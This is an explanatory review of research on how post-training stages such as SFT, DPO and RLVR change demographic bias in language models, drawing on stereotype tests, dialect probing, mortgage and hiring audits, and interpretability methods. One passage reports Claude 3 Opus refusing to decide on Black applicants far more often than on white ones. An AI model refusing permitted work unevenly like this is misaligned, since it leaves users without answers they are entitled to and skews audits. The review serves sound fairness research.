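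Some of these changes could be noise, since scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints. From step 130,000 to the end of the base model's training, the race score stayed between 0.575 and 0.634, so 0.563 is below that range. The nationality score also ended outside its earlier range. The gender score ended outside its range by only one pair, and the sexual orientation score stayed within its range. The changes for race and nationality are therefore the most likely to be real.

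Most of the change came from SFT, including 17 of the 19 pairs lost on race. RLVR changed no bias type by more than two pairs. On this test, the view holds well for RLVR but less well for SFT. OLMo 2 1B is a small chat model, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

### Associations in the training text

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes in the same way as they learn language, from words that often occur together. To test this, they measured *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) in samples of the training text:

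PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))]

Here *u* is a word for a group, *v* is a word for a trait, and P(u, v) is based on how often *v* appears within 40 words of *u*. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and a PMI of 2 means four times as often. For a test pair that describes Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people, the researchers subtract the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy".

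They then checked whether stronger stereotyped associations in the text went with stronger stereotyped preferences in the model, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent in the untrained model, significant from step 2,000 onwards, and fairly stable through post-training. A second model, Pythia 1B, showed the same early pattern with a different body of text.

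A correlation doesn't prove that these word pairs cause the preferences, but changing the training text does change the scores. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with the same design but trained on different mixtures of text. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 0.520 to 0.598. That gap of 7.8 percentage points is about nine times the largest change between stages of OLMo 2 1B's post-training. Part of it may be due to chance, because ten copies of a smaller model that differed only in their random seed varied by 3.9 points.

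The effect of pre-training text on bias is also hard to predict. Removing Reddit from one mixture brought gender scores closer to 0.5 on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, another stereotype test, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. So even if pre-training sets the bias, developers still wouldn't know which text to remove.

### Swapping internal states between models

A stable score could hide a change in how the model arrives at its preferences. Yahia and colleagues looked for such a change with *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal computation and measures the effect on its output. They used StereoSet sentences about gender, race and profession, and the procedure had three steps:

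1. The model reads the stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and layer.
2. The model reads them again with random noise added to its representation of the group word, such as "Italy". This weakens the preference for the stereotype.
3. The researchers repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state to its recorded value. They then measure how much of the lost preference returns:

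share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

In OLMo 2 1B, restoring the first-layer state at the group word recovered 70% of the lost gender preference before post-training and 69% after it. The researchers also inserted the base model's recorded state into the post-trained model, and vice versa, for OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At the group word, a state from the other model worked almost as well as the model's own. The share recovered differed by at most 0.024, and no difference was statistically significant.

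This is good evidence that post-training preserves the representations behind these preferences, but it covers only part of each preference. In OLMo 2 1B, the noise removed about 40% of the gender preference. The rest may have survived because some stereotyped words are more common than their counterparts. Agreement is also easy to find in the first layer, since post-training had barely changed the model's weights. The median cosine similarity between matching weight matrices was 0.995, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This is less of a concern because the results for later layers were broadly similar.

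A model can also keep a representation after post-training but rely on it more or less than before. The preference for stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5. It became 9% weaker in Llama 3.2, but that change was not statistically significant. Research on how models represent an applicant's race during mortgage decisions is more relevant to lenders, and it bears on the view that post-training hides bias.

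Anyone who repeats the comparison also has to choose the right base model. The published base version of OLMo 2 1B is not the checkpoint that its chat version was built from, and the similarity between their weights is close to zero. Comparing the two published models would therefore mix the effects of post-training with differences between two base models.

### Why reinforcement learning might preserve a bias

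Rajani and colleagues trained one model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT. They argue that GRPO amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces old ones with new ones. Both methods mostly changed the weights that control which earlier words the model attends to, but SFT changed them far more. SFT also made larger changes to the middle-layer weights that earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. If models store stereotypes in a similar way to facts, SFT is more likely than GRPO to overwrite them.

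This comparison may exaggerate the difference. SFT used a much higher learning rate, and the starting model had already been through RLVR, so another round of RLVR might change little.

However, published models show a similar contrast. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the versions they were trained from. RLVR left between 36% and 92% of the stored weights exactly the same, while SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8%. In one series of 8-billion-parameter models, SFT left 0.6% of the weights unchanged and the RLVR that followed left 69.5%.

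Rounding explains part of this apparent stability. The models store each weight with only two or three significant digits, so very small changes disappear. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the stability disappeared. They also found that which weights change depends heavily on the starting model. Five RLVR runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, two runs typically shared about 58% of the weights that either had changed, compared with the 43% expected by chance.

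Small changes in weights can still matter for loan decisions. For an applicant with a 50% chance of approval, a shift of 0.08 in log-odds changes that chance by two percentage points, which is as large as many of the effects in the loan audit.

Amplifying existing behaviour could also change the size of a bias without the model learning any new association. Suppose a model approves one group 60% of the time and another 55%, and training makes it more decisive by doubling its log-odds. The approval rates become 69% and 60%, so the gap grows from 5 points to about 9. If the rates had started at 95% and 90%, the gap would shrink to about 1 point. Under this mechanism, a bias would therefore keep its direction but not necessarily its size.

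### Changes in stories and opinions

Post-training can shift a model's output considerably while patterns from pre-training persist. Gadhia and colleagues collected Olmo 3 stories using prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no gender, and a classifier inferred each character's gender from the text. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. If the base model's characters were evenly split, 76% would be women after RLVR. But the most male-dominated occupations, such as carpenter and mechanic, were still the least likely to have a female character.

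The first jump may be partly due to a difference in prompts. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received the opening of a first-person story to continue, while the later versions received a request to write one. Those versions all had the same prompt, and the odds still rose by a further factor of about 1.4 from SFT to RLVR. This increase is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two stages overlap widely.

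The words in the SFT data don't explain the shift either. Female words appeared only 7.7% more often than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Simple word counts seem to give some indication of which stereotypes a model learns in pre-training, but they would not have predicted this change.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions whose majority answer differs between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

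On the questions covered by training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Models whose training ended with GRPO exaggerated it least. One likely reason is that a confident model often gives the same answer every time, which leaves GRPO no differences between answers to learn from.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove a preference. They first used SFT to give copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, some extreme. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning in every case, but DPO on a balanced mixture left it almost unchanged. In sequences that included GRPO, some strong leanings survived every mixture the researchers tried. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise found that PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, largely preserved the values that models learned during SFT.

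These results support the idea that reinforcement learning preserves existing preferences. The GRPO result is especially strong evidence because the training rewarded answers to the same questions the researchers later tested, so mathematics training would probably have had even less effect. But the leanings came from SFT, so a bias that survives RLVR could have come from SFT as easily as from pre-training.

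Choices between gambles also fit this pattern. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested the chat and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and found that neither DPO nor RLVR systematically changed their choices. At 7 billion parameters, the two versions already differed after SFT.

### A preference that appears at DPO

The best evidence against the view is a preference that base models lack. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a user message saying that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. Nguyen compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word across 400 versions, which balanced the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each.

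Most base models treated the coin as fair. After post-training, many gave a higher probability to the side that led to the harmless task. For the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B, that probability was about 83%.

Nguyen then tested each stage of two 32-billion-parameter models. In OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a chat model, the preference was absent in the base model and after SFT, then rose sharply at DPO. RLVR added nothing with plain-text prompts but increased the preference further with prompts in the model's chat format. In OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, the preference stayed close to the base model's level at every stage, although this model also went through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

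Nguyen attributes the difference between the two models to their preference data. The chat model learned from ranked answers to users, while the reasoning model learned from pairs that contrasted a strong reasoner's answer with a weak one's. Ettinger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the strong reasoner's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse on every test, whereas DPO on the pairs improved its mathematics and coding. If the contrast within pairs also matters for bias, DPO should teach a demographic preference mainly when the preferred and rejected answers treat groups differently. That seems more likely in rankings of chat answers than in rankings of mathematical reasoning.

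The comparison doesn't isolate the preference data, because the two models also had different SFT data. Developers also deliberately train for harmlessness, so it should be easier to instil than a preference for applicants with certain names. Still, Nguyen's results show that one stage of post-training can produce the kind of change needed for safety training to make models overcorrect in favour of minorities, as Arcuschin and colleagues suggest it does.

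An apparent change in values can also come from a change in how often a model refuses requests. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing fewer requests. A loan audit that ignored refusals could be misleading in the same way, since Claude 3 Opus refused to decide on Black applicants far more often than on white ones. Sun and colleagues could also partly predict the changes from the preference data before any training (a rank correlation of 0.74), which again suggests that the content of the data matters more than which training stage uses it.

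### Stereotype scores and decisions about people

The main problem with the evidence for this view is that most of it measures the probability of sentences rather than decisions. A model can learn that a stereotype is common in text without using it to decide on a loan. CrowS-Pairs also counts a pair the same whether the stereotyped sentence is slightly or much more probable, so the strength of a preference can change a lot without changing the score.

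The direction of bias in models' associations doesn't match the direction in their decisions well either. OLMo 2 1B still preferred stereotyped sentences about race and gender after post-training, but all the gender and racial biases that Arcuschin and colleagues reported in finished models favoured women or minorities. The mortgage audits fit the stereotypes better, because most models treated Black applicants or minority neighbourhoods worse. If pre-training associations do affect decisions, the effect must depend heavily on the task.

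Liu and colleagues provide a more direct check because they ran both kinds of test on the same models. For decisions, they used DiscrimEval, the 70 yes-or-no scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues wrote to test Claude 2.0. Liu and colleagues measured bias as the average size of seven demographic effects in log-odds, ignoring direction. The table gives results for prompts that state the person's demographics, averaged over the five training sequences and all the opinion mixtures.

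| Model | CrowS-Pairs, base | CrowS-Pairs, post-trained | DiscrimEval, base | DiscrimEval, post-trained | DiscrimEval, post-trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.635 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.508 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.686 | 0.659 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.043 |

CrowS-Pairs scores fell in all three models, but the demographic effect on direct decisions fell in one model, stayed the same in another and rose slightly in the third. CrowS-Pairs scores were fairly stable across the opinion mixtures in the training data, while the effects on decisions varied, especially when nearly all the answers came from one political party. A stable stereotype score is therefore poor evidence that a model's decisions have stayed the same.

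SFT generally changed DiscrimEval scores the most, and sequences ending in GRPO changed them less. The direction of the change depended on which group's opinions dominated the data and on whether the groups were defined by party, education or religion.

All these effects are small. When the chance of a "yes" is 50%, an effect of 0.05 shifts it by little more than one percentage point. Averaging the sizes of effects without their directions could also hide a change from favouring women to favouring men. And because every sequence began with SFT, the experiment can't show what GRPO alone would do to a base model.

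The ranking of the methods agrees with *Monocultural Biases*, in which SFT was the stage that worsened age bias in hiring. Both results suggest SFT deserves more attention than RLVR as a source of changes in decisions. A lender that fine-tunes an open model on its own loan files should therefore repeat its bias audit afterwards, even if the training examples never mention race or gender.

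## The view that post-training hides bias without removing it

Activation patching suggested that post-training leaves a model's representations of social groups largely intact. The model could still give fairer answers if post-training taught it to avoid stereotypes only in situations like those in its training examples. On this view, an audit that names a group will find little bias after post-training, but an audit that only implies the group will find about as much as before.

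*Overt bias* appears when the prompt names a group, for example by stating that an applicant is Black. *Covert bias* appears when the prompt only signals the group, for example through dialect or a name. Both terms describe the prompt, whereas "unverbalized" describes the chain of thought. If a model treats an applicant differently when the application states a race, but never cites race in its reasoning, its bias is overt but unverbalized.

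### Matched-guise probing

In the 1960s, sociolinguists played people recordings of the same message in two dialects or languages and asked them to judge the speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, turned this into a test for language models, called *matched-guise probing*. They used it to compare African American English with standardized American English:

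1. They take two texts with the same meaning. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other begins "I am so happy".
2. They insert each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. They compare the probabilities that the model gives to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word.

The association score of an adjective *x* is the average log ratio of these probabilities over *n* pairs of texts:

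q(x) = (1/n) Σ ln [P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English)]

If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the first text and 0.2% after the second, that pair contributes ln(1.5), or about 0.41. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets with translations into standard English and several wordings of the prompt. To measure overt bias, they named the racial group instead of quoting a speaker.

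The adjectives come from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which Americans chose the traits they thought best described various ethnic groups. GPT-2 and two other older models associated African American English most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five chosen for African Americans in 1933. When the prompt named African Americans, the models' associations were much more positive. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that the models weren't simply penalizing any departure from standard English.

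### Human feedback and GPT-3.5

The claim that training hides bias comes from a comparison of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, and GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. In the table, strength measures how strongly the model exhibits the stereotypes, and favourability is the average rating of the model's top five adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

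| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | Yes |
| Overt favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 | Yes |
| Covert strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | No |
| Covert favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | No |

The overt stereotypes became weaker and more positive, while the covert ones hardly changed. A non-significant result from nine prompts doesn't rule out a real change, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.6 for the change in covert favourability. Even the top of that range is below the 0.83-point improvement in overt favourability, so the contrast is fairly convincing. The further suggestion that human feedback strengthens covert prejudice has less support, because the rise in strength from 0.153 to 0.187 could easily be chance.

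Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers know about overt racism and train against it, but common feedback datasets have no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If that is right, the training may never have affected the covert associations, so "hiding" is a slightly misleading word.

However, the comparison can't show that human feedback caused the difference, because GPT-3.5 is a later model and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two.

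### One model, three kinds of preference training

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of the base model Llama 3 8B on the same human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used DPO for one copy and ORPO for another, which also learns directly from pairs of answers but uses a different formula. For a third, they used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method in which a reward model scores several answers to the same prompt and training compares each score with the average of the others.

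They then measured association scores for unfavourable, neutral and favourable traits. Each gap in the table is the average score for unfavourable traits minus the average for favourable ones. A positive gap means the model associates Black people, or speakers of African American English, more strongly with unfavourable traits than with favourable ones.

| Model | Covert score, unfavourable traits | Covert score, favourable traits | Covert gap | Overt gap |
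|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.176 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.243 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | −0.141 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 | 0.178 |

None of the methods reduced the covert gap, and DPO more than doubled it. This supports half of the claim about GPT-3.5, but the other half, that overt bias falls, is much less clear. ORPO reversed the overt gap, RLOO reduced it slightly and DPO increased it. Meta's Instruct version, which had far more post-training, has almost the same overt gap as the base model. The overt scores are noisy because they are based on only a handful of words, such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian".

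The results for occupations look more like those for GPT-3.5. When the prompt names race, Llama 3 Instruct associates Black people more with prestigious jobs than with low-prestige ones, and more strongly than the base model does (a gap of −0.54, compared with −0.22). When only the dialect differs, the association reverses, with a gap of 0.16 in Llama 3 Instruct and 0.10 in the base model.

The training may have been too limited to change the models much. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Two reward models scored the trained copies' answers. DPO raised both average scores, but ORPO and RLOO raised neither by much and lowered one of them. If RLOO barely made the answers more helpful or harmless, its failure to remove covert bias is weak evidence of what a full run of reinforcement learning would do. The experiment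 also did not directly test RLVR, because the reward came from a learned model.

#### SFT before preference training

Barnhart and colleagues also trained one copy with SFT on 100,000 examples before DPO. DPO then changed its associations much less than it did without SFT. The average change in overt trait scores was −0.032 with SFT and −0.365 without it. For covert trait scores on texts with matching meanings, the average changes were 0.053 and 0.175, respectively. The researchers conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases.

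If this holds generally, it matters for most released models, since developers usually do SFT first. It would also fit studies in which SFT changed decisions more than the later stages did. But the DPO run after SFT used batches twice as large as the other DPO run, with the same learning rate, so it made half as many updates to the weights. That could account for some of the difference.

#### Preference data in African American English

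Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 of the preference examples into African American English to test whether the models just needed more exposure to the dialect. DPO on this data shifted associations towards speakers of the dialect, but the overall pattern of bias persisted. This isn't quite a test of Hofmann and colleagues' explanation, because the translated examples train a model to give helpful and harmless answers in a conversation in African American English, not to judge two speakers equally.

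### Other dialects and other signals

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University extended the method to housing. They wrote 260 groups of sentences in four varieties of English: standard American, African American, standard Nigerian and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models then judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, giving over half a million scores, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

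The earlier work compared African American English with standard American English. These differ in both the race they signal and their social prestige, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The Nigerian varieties help because Standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin differ in prestige but both suggest a Nigerian speaker. If a model judged them very differently, prestige would be a better explanation than race.

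Overt bias is sometimes larger than covert bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that calling someone a dialect speaker increased bias more than quoting the person in dialect. The mortgage audit of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback, found a much larger approval gap when the application stated the applicant's race than when a name implied it.

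Developers may have trained models to describe Black people favorably when asked, but paid less attention to German dialects or mortgage forms. Post-training would then reduce bias on the kinds of prompts it covers, whether or not those prompts name the group. This explanation fits the evidence better than a general rule that training removes overt bias and leaves covert bias.

The format of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate matching tweets in the two American dialects, either separately or next to each other, and found more bias when the model compared them directly. A model that ranks a lender's applicants against each other may therefore show more bias than an audit of single applications would find.

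### Extra reasoning for counter-stereotypical pairs

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) looked for hidden bias in the length of a model's reasoning. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people usually sort words into categories faster when the pairings match a stereotype. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in November 2026.

In their version, the prompt gives a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career", and asks the model to sort the name "Steve". In the other condition, the rule assigns men to family. The rule determines the correct answer in both cases, so Lee and Lai compared how many reasoning tokens the model used before answering. In their example, sorting "Steve" takes 64 tokens under the first rule and 192 under the second.

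They ran ten such tests on five reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule contradicted the usual association, with significant effects in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 had smaller effects in eight. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used about 47 to 67 more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched it.

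Lee and Lai attribute Claude's pattern to safety mechanisms. If they are right, post-training can change how a model reasons about groups, not only its final answers, contrary to this view. But reasoning length is an indirect measure. All five models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so part of the effect may come from following any rule that contradicts common associations. Claude also discussed whether the task involved bias far more often in its reasoning than the other models did, but Lee and Lai found that this didn't explain the differences between conditions.

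The experiment didn't compare any model with its earlier versions, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning created, preserved or weakened these patterns.

### Equal mortgage decisions and different internal states

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England examined the internals of models that make fair decisions. They gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of mortgage applications, 1,500 in all, that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or typically white name.

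The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 favouring the Black one. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts puts the gap between about −0.5 and 0.7 percentage points, so even a two-point effect like those in the loan audit is very unlikely here.

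To see whether the model still distinguished the two groups, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded its internal state at the last word of the prompt, where it is about to give its decision. At each layer *l*, they averaged the difference between the paired states:

μˡ = (1/N) Σ (hˡ for the Black name − hˡ for the white name)

The length of this vector grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann read this as a demographic signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses just before the output.

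The measurements don't fully support that reading. The internal states also get larger from layer to layer, and the difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it hardly grew relative to the rest of the state. The drop at the end may simply result from the rescaling that models of this kind apply to the state just before producing an output.

#### Steering the decision

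A difference in internal states might have no effect on the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann tested this by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the difference vector to the state while the model processes an application:

new state = old state ± α μˡ

In the 100 pairs tested, the model had approved 32 applicants with white names. Pushing the model's activations for these 32 towards the Black names at layers 18 to 24, with α = 40, turned almost all the approvals into denials. Pushing the activations for approved applicants with Black names towards the white names rarely changed the decision, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals.

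Some of this asymmetry is expected. If a push towards the Black names lowers the chance of approval, the opposite push should raise it, so it wouldn't turn approvals into denials. But the opposite push also didn't turn denials into approvals, which is odd. Perhaps the denied applications were further from the model's threshold, or perhaps the push works in only one direction, as Tripathy and Buckmann believe.

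The results also varied by model. Qwen2.5 14B made equally fair decisions, but steering worked best on approved applicants with Black names and in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering didn't reliably change decisions and often stopped the model from giving a valid answer. Steering made one model reject white applicants and another reject Black ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single suppressed prejudice that all the models learned from the same kind of text.

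As a placebo, the researchers built vectors from pairs of names of the same race, and these flipped far fewer decisions. This suggests that race matters and not just any change of name. But the placebo vectors were much shorter than the race vectors, so multiplying them by the same α produces a smaller change. A fairer placebo would first scale them to the same length as the race vectors.

### When information inside a model counts as bias

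Representing race is arguably not bias in itself. A model has to represent names to understand an application, and it may need to recognise that a name is typically Black to answer a question about census data or American history. If *bias* means a change in decisions caused by an attribute, a representation of race is bias only if ordinary inputs make the model act on it.

The steering experiment doesn't resolve this objection, because no real application would change the model's state the way the researchers did. With α = 40, they added 40 times the average difference between a Black and a white name, or about 40% of the size of the whole state.

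The first of Tripathy and Buckmann's two further arguments rests on an experiment in which they retrained 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs, with a loss that pushed approvals for Black names towards zero. The model quickly learned to discriminate. But this mainly shows that a model that can tell names apart can learn to use them in its decisions, which would also be true of a model with no prejudice.

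Second, they had another model search for instructions that would make Gemma deny Black applicants. Four searches produced these results on new applications:

| Instruction to the model | Approved, white names | Approved, Black names | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge "social credibility", including name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% | 27.6 |
| Judge how well name and location fit together | 24.4% | 2.8% | 21.6 |
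| Judge "Professional Pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% | 7.8 |
| Look harder at applicants who seem atypical | 19.6% | 17.8% | 1.8 |

None of the instructions mentions race, but the two with by far the largest gaps tell the model to consider the applicant's name. The third is more worrying because it mentions only careers, neighbourhoods and institutional standards, which a careless lender might well write, and it still produced a gap of almost eight points. An automated search chose that wording because it produced bias, so the result is weak evidence of how often normal prompts would produce it. But it does show that a model can treat groups equally under one prompt and unequally under another.

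The dialect studies come closer to meeting the objection, because they change only the text that the model reads, not its internal states. Hofmann and colleagues also tested decisions, by having models judge hypothetical trials. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant's statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. But the defendant's statement was a tweet and the only evidence in the case, so the setting is far from ordinary.

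Barnhart and colleagues measured only associations, and the models in Lee and Lai's test had to follow a rule, so neither experiment shows that the bias would affect a real choice. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* and found that stronger implicit associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decisions. This is some evidence that such associations matter, but a correlation doesn't establish that they caused the choices.

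### Hiring gaps that appear in realistic prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) addresses the objection most directly. Karvonen and Marks started with a simple hiring test, in which a model reads a resume and decides whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the models' decisions showed almost no difference by race or gender.

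Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the instructions against bias remained in place. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white candidates or women over men. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models.

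Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. If a model accepts nearly everyone, even a strong preference barely shows. An instruction to be highly selective makes more candidates borderline, so the same preference would have a larger effect. In that case, the added context revealed a bias the model already had.

#### Removing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks next tested whether the models' internal representations of race and gender caused the gaps. Their method, affine concept editing, works as follows:

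1. Give the model prompts that differ in race or gender, and average its internal states for each group. The prompts came from Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic scenarios, not from the resumes.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, scale it by how much each component normally varies, and treat the result as the direction *u* for that attribute.
3. Find each group's average position along *u*, and let *b* be the midpoint.
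4. Whenever the model reads a resume, move its state to *b* along that direction and leave the rest alone.

Apart from the scaling, the edit to a state *v* is

v′ = v + (b − v·u) u

If the average positions were 2 for one group and 6 for the other, every candidate would end up at 4. The model could then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

The edit reduced the gaps, which had been as large as 12 points, to usually less than 1 point and at most 2.5 points. It changed average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma 2 and Mistral, and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

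This is much better evidence of a causal role than the mortgage steering, which added 40 times the usual amount of information. Karvonen and Marks removed information that was already there, and a gap produced by ordinary hiring prompts mostly disappeared. The directions came from different prompts, so they don't depend on quirks of the resumes.

In one test, the resumes had no names and signaled race more covertly, by mentioning membership in an alumni network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. Models showed a racial bias here too, and removing the race direction reduced it. The colleges also differ in prestige and location, but if those were the only reasons for the gap, an edit aimed at race should have had little effect.

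#### What was hidden

These results show that a bias can stay hidden in a simple test and affect decisions in a realistic one, but not that post-training hid it. The simple test's results looked fair because the prompt was undemanding, included an instruction against bias, or both.

The direction of the gaps is also a problem for this view. If post-training covers up stereotypes from pre-training, a more demanding prompt should bring back a preference for white or male candidates. Karvonen and Marks instead found a preference for Black and female candidates in every model. That looks more like something post-training added, perhaps through overcorrection, although nobody has shown this for hiring.

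Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't separate the stages either. The base version of Gemma 3 12B approved every mortgage application regardless of credit score, so its decisions can't be used to measure bias before post-training. They write that the role of instruction tuning remains unclear. A better test would run simple and realistic hiring prompts on a checkpoint after SFT, when a model can usually follow the prompt, and again after each later stage. If post-training hides bias, the demographic gap should shrink on the simple prompts and stay the same on the realistic ones.

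## Whether written reasoning reduces demographic effects or creates them

A model's hiring decisions can look fair under one prompt and be biased under another, and they can also change when the model reasons before it answers. Long written reasoning is the most visible effect of RLVR, so if a model's treatment of applicants changes after RLVR, the cause may be the text it now writes before each decision, even if its associations with names and groups have not changed.

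### The effect of thinking and the effect of training

Some reasoning models let users switch thinking off. Comparing one model's answers with thinking on and off isolates the effect of the reasoning, because the weights stay the same. Both sets of answers come from the trained model, so the comparison doesn't show what training changed. To measure that, researchers have to compare the model with an earlier version in the same thinking mode.

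Suppose a chat model that answers directly approves women 1 percentage point more often than men. After RLVR, this effect size Δ is 3 points with thinking off and 2 points with thinking on. The total change is

Δ(after, on) − Δ(before, off) = [Δ(after, off) − Δ(before, off)] + [Δ(after, on) − Δ(after, off)]

or (3 − 1) + (2 − 3) = 1 point. Training added 2 points and thinking removed 1. An auditor who compared only the old chat model with the new reasoning model would find an increase and might wrongly blame the reasoning.

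The effects of thinking and training are harder to separate in practice. Training also shapes how a model reasons, so the effect of thinking depends partly on training. Researchers usually switch thinking off by giving the model an empty or already finished block of reasoning, which may be unlike anything it saw in training. If this makes the model's answers worse, a comparison of its decisions with and without thinking partly measures that decline.

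### Implicit associations

The best evidence that thinking reduces bias comes from *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), which used a word test based on the Implicit Association Test. In the version about gender and careers, the model receives a shuffled list of career and family words and writes a man's or a woman's name, such as "Ben" or "Julia", next to each. The score is the share of career words paired with Ben plus the share of family words paired with Julia, minus 1. If the model gives Ben five of seven career words and Julia three of seven family words, the score is 5/7 + 3/7 − 1, or 0.14. A score of 0 is balanced and 1 is fully stereotyped.

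Apsel and Jones ran tests of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, 50 times each. The table gives the average scores.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off | Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
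| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's result is the most informative because its score fell by 69% within a single model. GPT's score fell by as much in relative terms, but that comparison is between two different models, so the fall could also reflect differences in their training. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

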